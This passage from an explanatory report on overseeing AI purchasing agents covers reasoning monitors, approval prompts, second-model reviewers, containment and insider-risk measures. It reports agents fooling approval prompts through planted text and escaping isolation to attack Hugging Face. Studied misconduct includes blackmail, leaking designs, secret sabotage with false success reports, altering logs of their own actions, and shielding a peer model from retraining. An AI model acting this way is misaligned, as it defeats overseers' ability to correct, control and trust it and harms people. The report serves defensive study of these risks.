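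Monitorability matters most to the company. If reading the model's reasoning helps the company catch bad payments, it doesn't need a complete account of the model's computation. The company has to test this on payments, because success at another task is weak evidence that it will work for them.

The test would also need repeating with each new model. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when told someone was monitoring them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor as a result.

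In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned, and other tests support this. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also raise fewer flags when the model reveals less there, so the number of flags alone can't prove that Astra is better aligned. Written reasoning can help a company find problems, but a lack of warning signs in it doesn't prove that an action is safe.

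OpenAI now also monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This gives customers some protection without any work on their part. A company still needs its own checks, since OpenAI has no reason to know which invoices the company disputes.

### Privacy

Monitoring the assistant means monitoring everyone who writes to it. Its prompts may contain Keller's private remarks, a supplier's bank details or a colleague's explanation for missing work. A complete log collects all this in one place, where a thief or a curious administrator could find it.

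IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's internal monitor reads whole conversations, including the agent's reasoning, but shows staff only those that appear problematic. The purchasing department could do the same, and delete most prompts after a set period. Early deletion makes it harder to investigate an injection discovered months later, so the company might keep records of payments longer than records of ordinary correspondence. The Frontier Model Forum still lists monitoring that protects users' privacy among the open problems for agents.

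### Logs without a common format

Investigators often have to combine records from several companies. The model's developer, the maker of the harness and the supplier of the finance system may each use a different name for the same agent or task. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary of more than 80 comments sent to NIST, reports that the Partnership on AI, the software company Splunk and the research centre CSET all describe logging standards as underdeveloped. Until a common format exists, the company using the agent can at least give each task one identifier and require every tool to record it.

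Log size is another problem. An agent such as Codex resends its whole history to the model at every step, so a log that saves each prompt in full stores the same text repeatedly. If each of 200 steps adds one page, the log takes up 1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100 pages instead of 200. The company can avoid this by storing each page once and recording which pages the model received at each step.

### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

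After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to be able to halt agents mid-task and reverse their actions. Stopping an agent is technically simple, because the harness can block its next tool call. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra alerts people who can stop a workload.

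*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes, however, that interrupting an agent can cause different failures depending on the order of its actions. If the procurement assistant pays an invoice before marking it as paid, a stop between the two steps could lead to a second payment later. If it marks the invoice first, the supplier may never get its money. The finance system can prevent both failures by making the payment and the record a single operation that happens either completely or not at all.

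Stopping one run may leave other copies of the agent working, so the company should also revoke the agent's credentials. The authorisation server can stop issuing new tokens at once, but the finance system may accept an existing token until it expires, unless the system checks the token with the server before each payment.

Undoing the agent's actions is harder. The company can restore an earlier version of the assistant's instructions and delete a false memory, but it can't make a supplier forget a confidential price, and a bank may be unable to recover money that a stranger has withdrawn. The software company Elastic, in comments to NIST summarised by Wallsten and Oh Lam, proposes systems that isolate a suspicious agent and roll back its changes before the damage spreads. Rollback works best when the changes stay inside the systems of the company using the agent.

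The company can give analysts time to respond by holding each payment for a few hours after the assistant approves it. If analysts usually resolve an alert within two hours, a four-hour hold lets them cancel most of the bad payments they detect. Urgent invoices would need an exception.

The base rate also affects what an alert should trigger automatically. With 1,000 false alarms a day, stopping the agent every time would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Holding a single payment interrupts much less, so the company can do that on weak evidence and stop the agent only when several alerts point to the same problem.

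## Does human approval of an agent's actions help?

An alert may come only after the money has gone, so companies also require a second person to approve a large payment before it goes out. The usual arrangement is separation of duties, which divides a process so that nobody can complete it alone. The purchasing clerk who requests a payment can't approve it, and neither she nor the approver can change the bank accounts in the supplier file.

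A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and anyone she asks may report her. Separation also protects against mistakes, because the approver may notice something the clerk overlooked. Suppose each of them misses 10% of false invoices. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% get past both. If the approver signs whatever the clerk sends, 10% still get through.

### From a second signature to a prompt

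AI agents get human approval through approval prompts. Before the harness runs a tool call, it pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse it. Many products also let the user allow all similar calls from then on. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval.

An approval prompt lacks much of what makes separation of duties work. The person who answers it usually gave the agent the task, so she wants the work finished, and it can't continue until she responds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. An agent can also produce in minutes the few dozen requests that an approver in a finance department sees in a day.

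### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automatic check.

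Surveys by researchers outside the company also suggest that many developers pay little attention to approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of the 203 developers surveyed often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who had heard of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents.

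People outside the software industry did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these improper actions. The prompts described each action in plain language, and improper requests were common, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one technical command among many harmless ones. Some of the improper actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed, but 35% let the assistant read their bank transactions.

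Results for browser agents are similarly mixed. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Human supervision helped avoid the manipulation, but supervisors had to concentrate harder and their attention narrowed.

Security researchers had seen much of this before agents existed. Few people read or understood the permission screens that apps showed at installation, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked familiar. But well-designed warnings can work. In the phishing trial by Lain and colleagues, short warnings above emails were effective, and they appeared only when software had found something suspicious. When a prompt appears before every command, the user can't tell from it which commands deserve attention.

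### Why approval fails

One reason reviewers miss dangerous actions is the number of requests they receive. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. In the second, routine requests use up the attention that a dangerous one would need, even though the system seems safer. The paper models this effect without testing it on people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. Some users avoid approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them.

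Habit can also weaken review when requests are less frequent. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they left fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but the researchers didn't measure its quality.

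Even a careful user may be unable to judge an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers supervised an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code which passed the visible tests. They fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they were confident the code met the requirements.

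The approval prompt may be misleading if the suspect agent wrote it. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Verifiable Action Card* that many confirmations take their wording from the model or from the web page it is reading, and an attacker can influence both. If a forged email has convinced the procurement assistant that Orlo changed banks, its prompt may read "Pay Orlo's March invoice to its updated account?"

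Even an accurate approval prompt can leave out what makes an action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

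Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with tasks that included procurement.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
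| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The benefit of arranging it better is uncertain, because only 20 people saw each version and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. People also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description, so they are practical for a company only if there are few of them.

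### Letting a second model decide

A second model can check every action in seconds, without fatigue. In August 2026 Anthropic made such a check, called auto mode, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. When fixed rules don't decide whether an action may run, the second model compares the action with the user's request. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly.

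In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall in longer sessions. It was less reliable at judging what a user had authorised. An early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

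The same experiment suggests that people and the model tend to miss the same commands. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the model missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the errors had been independent, these shares would have been about equal. Some commands apparently looked harmless to both. Blocking every command that either reviewer refused would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% for the model alone to 89.6%, though more attentive people might have raised it further.

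Two models may share even more errors, because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. A model that reviews itself is the clearest case. *SEAM* (2026) asked agents that operate a computer through its screen to judge a step before confirming it, which reduced harmful confirmations by only 5 to 12 percentage points. The agents often recognised a problem if the relevant fact was on the current screen, but rarely if they had read it several screens earlier.

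A separate reviewer helps more, but an attack that fools the agent can still get past the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned a test of injection attacks on its own agent and on OpenAI's Codex. Having a second model review Codex's actions cut the attack success rate by about 70%, from 19.0% with full access to 5.8%. Claude's latest models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds.

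Using models from different developers doesn't help if they all rely on the same misleading evidence. Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 models from nine developers an agent's request to email a report to the user's boss. The agent had added a hidden copy to an outside address without mentioning it in its description. All 15 models approved the request when they saw only the description and refused it when they saw the actual tool call. Across the full set of attacks, showing the tool call raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

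Kodathala and colleagues conclude that an approval protects an action only if someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and if the approval applies to exactly the action that the system then carries out. A "yes" typed into a chat that the agent can write to fails the first condition, and permission for a whole session fails the second.

A second model in the purchasing department would therefore need to get the purchase order and the supplier file directly from the company's systems, and it shouldn't read the supplier's email or the assistant's summary of it. If it sees only the payment request, as in auto mode, planted text can't deceive it, but it also can't tell whether the assistant took the account number from the supplier file or from a stranger. Software has to supply the number's source. Even then, a false record in the company's files would mislead both models.

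### Deciding what needs a person

The Frontier Model Forum recommends human confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but warns that prompts may create an illusion of oversight if users click through them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to reduce the number of prompts. The company sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether it can undo them. Rules then block the most dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging low-risk steps and checking them later may be enough.

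The purchasing department could adopt these rules:

- block any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier file;
- allow payments of up to €5,000 if the invoice, purchase order and delivery receipt agree;
- ask a person about larger payments, and about invoices that differ from the order.

If the assistant makes 4,000 payments a month, asking a person to approve each one would produce around 190 prompts per working day, which would take 16 hours to review at five minutes each. If only 2% of payments need approval, there would be about four prompts a day, which would take 20 minutes. Approval prompts still don't protect against actions that the rules wrongly allow, as with the `ping` command that leaked keys from Claude Code.

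The company should write these rules itself instead of leaving them to each user. When Yan let participants set rules in advance, they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the improper actions they were asked about, more than people who had set no rules. Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough either. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and people decided on the other ten, including all seven improper ones. They still approved the improper actions 46% of the time. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so these participants probably needed better information more than fewer questions.

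### One payment by the assistant

Suppose Orlo sends an invoice for €14,900 and the assistant requests payment. The amount is over €5,000, so the finance system holds the payment and asks a colleague in the accounts department. Keller shouldn't be the one to approve it, because she gave the assistant the task. The finance system, and not the assistant's model, fills in the request:

| Item | Value | Source |
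|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Pay Orlo's invoices if they match the contract | Keller, today at 10:10 |
| Payee and account | Orlo, account ending 4471 | Supplier file, unchanged for two years |
| Amount to pay | €14,900 | Invoice in an email from outside |
| Amount ordered | €12,600 | Purchase order entered by Keller |
| Goods received | All | Receipt signed by the warehouse |
| Effect | Pays €2,300 more than the company ordered; hard to reverse after 16:00 | Calculated by the finance system |

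The colleague can see that the €2,300 difference needs an explanation and where each figure came from, without having to understand a technical command or trust the assistant's account of the invoice. The difference may be a legitimate freight charge, so a rule that refused every mismatch would delay payments to honest suppliers. She can check the contract or phone Orlo on the number in the company's records.

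If she approves, the finance system should tie her approval to this account and amount, and accept it only once. European rules already require this kind of link for many electronic payments that people authorise, so changing the payee or the amount invalidates the approval. The system should also add up recent payments to each supplier, because otherwise the assistant could avoid the prompt by splitting the payment into three instalments of less than €5,000.

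The colleague may still approve out of habit after months of honest invoices. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. The company can also occasionally insert false invoices, with payment disabled, to measure how many its approvers catch. This might also make them more attentive, but perhaps only briefly. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers who had just seen the agent fail visibly fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the next task. When a task without faults came in between, they fixed 1 of 11.

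## Do insider-risk measures work when the agent itself pursues the wrong goal?

An approver sees one payment at a time, while a disloyal employee can keep looking for payments that nobody checks. Security specialists call the danger from such employees insider risk. To reduce it, companies also vet a purchasing clerk before hiring her, watch for signs of trouble afterwards, and rely on her loyalty and her fear of getting caught. The procurement assistant poses a similar danger if, without any outsider's involvement, it pays disputed invoices to shorten its list of overdue ones.

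In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer argue that many insider-risk measures could apply to AI systems. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Organisations trust people by giving them access to things of value, and insiders exploit that access for unauthorised purposes. Replacing "person" with "entity" extends the definition to AI. An assistant that pays disputed invoices then counts as an insider, whether or not anything in its model resembles a human motive.

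They divide protective measures into three groups:

- pre-trust measures, which come before the organisation grants access, such as vetting;
- in-trust measures, which continue while someone has access, such as monitoring and "aftercare";
- foundations, which support the other two, such as governance and risk management.

Martin and Mercer admit that personnel security is still fairly immature as a field, and that good evidence is lacking for many of its customary methods. Practitioners struggle to identify reliable early signs of trouble in people, and know even less about what to look for in an AI system. If a measure fails on an AI agent, it may never have worked well on people either.

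### The 2025 experiments

Much of the early evidence on AI insiders came from simulations. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut Alex down that afternoon. In the espionage scenario, Alex had access to a military contractor's confidential designs, and a competitor asked for them.

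The researchers varied whether Alex faced replacement by a newer model and whether its goal conflicted with the company's direction. In the goal conflict, they told Alex to serve American interests while the company moved towards a global outlook. They never asked for anything harmful. For some of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model chose the harmful action.

| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Espionage, with goal conflict only |
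|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both conditions, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. The models therefore didn't cause harm at random. Several acknowledged in their written reasoning that an action was unethical and then took it.

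A model's result in one test was a poor predictor of its result in another. GPT-4.1 didn't blackmail Kyle when only its own replacement was at stake, but it leaked the designs in 99 of 100 runs when it had a conflicting goal. Misalignment can also help a manipulator. Alex had no proof that the request came from a real competitor, so a fraudster who knew Alex's goal could have sent the same email.

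The researchers then tried direct prohibitions, much like those in an access agreement that a clerk signs. They told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information to outsiders. Its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% and its espionage rate from 96% to 75%, but both rates were still too high for a company to rely on the instructions.

### Were the scenarios too contrived?

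The researchers rewrote the prompts until Claude models misbehaved, and they closed off the honest alternatives. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the rest of the board was unreachable. The prompts also mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have led models to treat the affair as something they were meant to use. Anthropic acknowledges these limits and knew of no such case in real use at the time. The rates therefore show that models were capable of this behaviour, but not how often a company should expect it.

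The rates are also out of date. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. The company now thinks its earlier safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, didn't prepare models for work with tools.

Newer models still fail in other simulations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put 12 models in charge of an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory. The agent had objected that the experiment would stop an AI model from withdrawing its consent, and the project's leader had overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported a success. It interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight more. The other 11 models interfered secretly in only one of their 220 combined runs, but many did so openly,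 including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven of 20. Open interference is easier to correct, but the agent has still overridden its principal.

Lynch and colleagues searched for such failures, mostly in a few models, so these figures should not be used to rank models. In another of their scenarios, which is closer to purchasing, a founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back. The records included a $35,000 payment to the founder. In one run, the agent sent the misleading figure and later removed the payment from the record. In another, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice but later warned the investors without telling the founder.

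If Keller were the dishonest one, the company wouldn't want the assistant to help her or to email suppliers about its suspicions. Companies give staff a confidential way to report misconduct. The assistant could have one too, such as a tool that sends messages only to the company's auditors.

By 2026 there were also real incidents. Lynch and colleagues describe one in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Two events that summer did more harm.

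### A place in a gym class

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an Australian man's AI assistant had exploited a gym's booking system. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, according to the Australian cyber security organisation AUSCERT (2026). When he asked it to book a class, it found a way to reserve places weeks earlier than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could improve his position on a waiting list. The assistant removed another member's booking, described the removal as a test of its capabilities, and later admitted it couldn't restore the place.

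Nobody had manipulated the assistant, and it seems to have pursued only its user's goal. The Australian Signals Directorate treated the case as an example of goal misalignment, in which an agent achieves an objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the booking system didn't stop one user from cancelling another's reservation. The assistant also didn't need its user's approval before it changed something that belonged to someone else. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) summarises the Directorate's advice, which addresses both missing controls. The Directorate tells users to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review their actions, and tells online services to look for flaws in their own software.

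Insider-risk measures would have done little for the member who lost a place. They protect an organisation from those it has chosen to trust, and the gym had never chosen to trust this assistant. They would also do little for a purchasing department's suppliers, who have no say in which model the company uses.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It had also removed some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the models' full ability.

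The agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

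The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents had found how to work out the flags without exploiting the flaw, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so they could have submitted the flags days earlier and passed.

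Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more. Neither suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face, and one of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined in. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, but continued after another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack for persistence and collaboration, which many employers also look for.

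Several kinds of control failed:

- Isolation failed because the agents could reach one another and the internet through a shared service for installing software.
- Monitoring failed because OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors of written reasoning for these tests. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know its agents were attacking. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the agents had gained control of a Hugging Face server.
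- Escalation failed because a team had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July didn't know how serious this was. They had the service repaired, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

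METR's inquiry also had limits. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered and could redact the report. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading and expect some errors remain.

### Can containment hold a capable model?

People have drawn two lessons from what happened in July. One is that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a weakness in whatever confines it. OpenAI had tested its isolated environments, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared service and restarted the tests, the agents were communicating again within about a day.

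The number of agents made this more likely. If each of 10,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Once one agent shared its route on the message board, the others didn't have to find their own.

The other reading is that OpenAI hadn't finished building its containment, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports this reading. OpenAI had blocked direct internet connections, but the shared service could still make requests on an agent's behalf, so the containment lacked complete mediation, which requires checking every access. The service also gave agents more access than they needed to install software, and its shared storage let supposedly separate agents exchange messages. The paper concludes that these failures don't prove containment ineffective.

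What happened in July fits the second reading better. The agents used a path that a stricter design would have removed, and OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught them. But OpenAI wasn't running a complete design, so nobody has shown that one would have contained the agents. The paper concedes that containment is hard to build when it depends on large, general-purpose services, and most companies use such services for email and payments. A company should therefore remove the shared paths it can find, and still plan to detect and stop an agent that finds another.

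The procurement assistant is less likely to behave this way than the agents in the test. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's ordinary harness and instructions. Such attempts are still possible, though, and a company that removes safeguards to make an agent more capable loses some of this protection.

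### Vetting an agent by testing it

A company vets a clerk by looking at her past. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is testing before release, which a developer can repeat thousands of times with small variations. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%, and 10,000 with 0.03%. If the procurement assistant makes 48,000 payments a year, a 0.03% failure rate would mean about 14 bad ones.

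The company should also test the assistant as it will use it, because a developer can't foresee every customer's instructions. In the espionage scenario, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals. The model leaked the designs in 2% of runs when its goal put ethical principles first and in 84% when its goal was individual autonomy. A purchasing department could run its assistant on a copy of the finance system, tell it to keep overdue invoices low, and check how it handles disputed invoices. The department would need to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the instructions.

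Even if the company repeats a test many times, the result is misleading if the model behaves differently when tested. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether it was in a test or a real deployment before it acted. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of the runs it called tests.

Asking the question also seems to have changed the model's behaviour. Claude called the situation real in 21.4% of runs and a test in 64.8%, and gave no answer in the rest. Even if it had blackmailed Kyle every time it gave no answer, the overall blackmail rate would have been under 30%, compared with at least 86% without the question.

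A model's statement that it is in a test may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so researchers have also examined models' internal workings. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, the blackmail rate rose to about 7%. The original result apparently depended partly on the model recognising the test, although suppressing those signals may also have disrupted the model in other ways.

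A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any better. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test more often than any other model, but it also sabotaged the experiment most often. It did so secretly in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in four of the eight in which it didn't.

People also behave well in interviews, which is why vetting relies on records from before the applicant knew about the job. The company can run a similar check on a new model by giving it copies of real invoices as they arrive and having its payment tool record the payments it would make without sending any money. Little that the model is shown then differs from real work. This won't reveal how the model would behave in a rare situation that doesn't arise during the trial.

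### Aftercare for something without a private life

After hiring, companies look for changes in an employee's circumstances, such as lasting dissatisfaction or unexplained money. An AI agent has neither, but it can still come under pressure. In Anthropic's experiments, the pressure came from a conflicting goal or a plan to replace the agent, and in July it came largely from tasks the agents couldn't solve.

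A company can watch for such conditions and often remove them. Suppose Keller tells the assistant to have no overdue invoices by the end of the month, but three suppliers are still in dispute with the company, so the assistant can't meet the target honestly. It should be able to report this and stop, and Keller should exclude disputed invoices from the target.

Developers are working on the same problem. OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic advises caution when strongly instructing a model to pursue a particular goal.

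### Deterrence and loyalty

Deterrence has no clear equivalent for an agent, which can't lose a job or go to prison. In the blackmail scenario, the threat of replacement led several models to behave worse. But those models faced replacement whatever they did, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond if it could avoid replacement by following the rules.

In July the agents did respond to an expected penalty. They held back the flags they had worked out because they thought the scoring program would reject them, then looked for ways to deceive it instead of giving up. At least 20% of the agents in the study by Wijk and colleagues showed interest in altering records of their own actions, and about 7% altered small parts of them in trials. The expected penalty had deterred one kind of cheating but encouraged something worse. Employees threatened with punishment may also hide what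 they have done, but they usually have more to lose by continuing than by stopping.

Loyalty is also difficult to transfer to AI agents. The nearest equivalent may be training a model to have stable values. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about AI systems that act well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. But a model trained this way learns general principles, which may sometimes conflict with its employer's wishes. In the laboratory scenario, the models that overrode the project's leader often acted out of concern for another AI model's welfare.

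Agents can also prioritize other agents' interests. In July, some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and many joined the attack partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together on shared tasks, and believes this habit spread to situations where they should have worked alone. Companies also encourage staff to help colleagues, but expect them to refuse if a colleague proposes a crime.

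### Retraining and replacement

An AI model that pursues the wrong goal can be easier to correct or replace than a dishonest employee. Its developer can retrain it, and a company using it can switch to another model in an afternoon, while an employer can't change an employee's character and may need months to replace her. After the July attack, OpenAI restricted access to the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training.

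Retraining works only if it changes more than the behaviour someone noticed. In another experiment in *Teaching Claude why*, researchers trained a model on examples of good behaviour that closely resembled their tests, and its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. The model did as well after training on material in which it gave thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. This training needed far less data, and the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations because the material was so unlike the tests.

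Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. When a model's developer says it has fixed a problem, a company should therefore ask how the new model does on tests that were not used in training.

The developer also needs to know what caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedy would address the cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had then rewarded it. An employer can also reward cheating by paying a bonus for meeting a target.

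Replacement also has drawbacks, because the company loses a model whose habits it knows and has to test the new one from the beginning. The blackmail experiments also suggest the simple precaution of keeping plans to replace the assistant out of the mailbox it reads. Companies already take similar care when they dismiss staff, often removing their access before or during the meeting where they tell them.

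### Copies that fail together

Dishonest employees usually act alone or have to recruit accomplices, who may report them. Copies of a model share whatever training produced the wrong goal, so they may pursue it together without anyone persuading them. An outsider's attack that works on one copy can also work on the others, but a shared wrong goal is harder to notice because no suspicious email precedes it.

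A reviewing model can also become unreliable when it shares the agent's goal. In another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a model ran a simulated workplace in which a second model openly refused an order, and then had to label the second model as compliant or non-compliant. The first model knew that developers would use a non-compliant label to train such refusals away. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, whereas GPT-5.4 never did. When the researchers reversed the consequences of the labels, the models made no errors in 30 runs. The Claude models evidently could apply the rule but didn't when they objected to the consequences.

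Suppose the procurement assistant pays disputed invoices because its model has learned to favour small suppliers. If a copy of the same model reviews those payments, it may approve them for the same reason. A model from another developer would be a better check, as would a fixed rule that blocks payment of any disputed invoice.

METR's investigators faced this problem when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts, because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol's analysis was often written from the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and in one case it didn't make clear that an action had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but couldn't rule them out.

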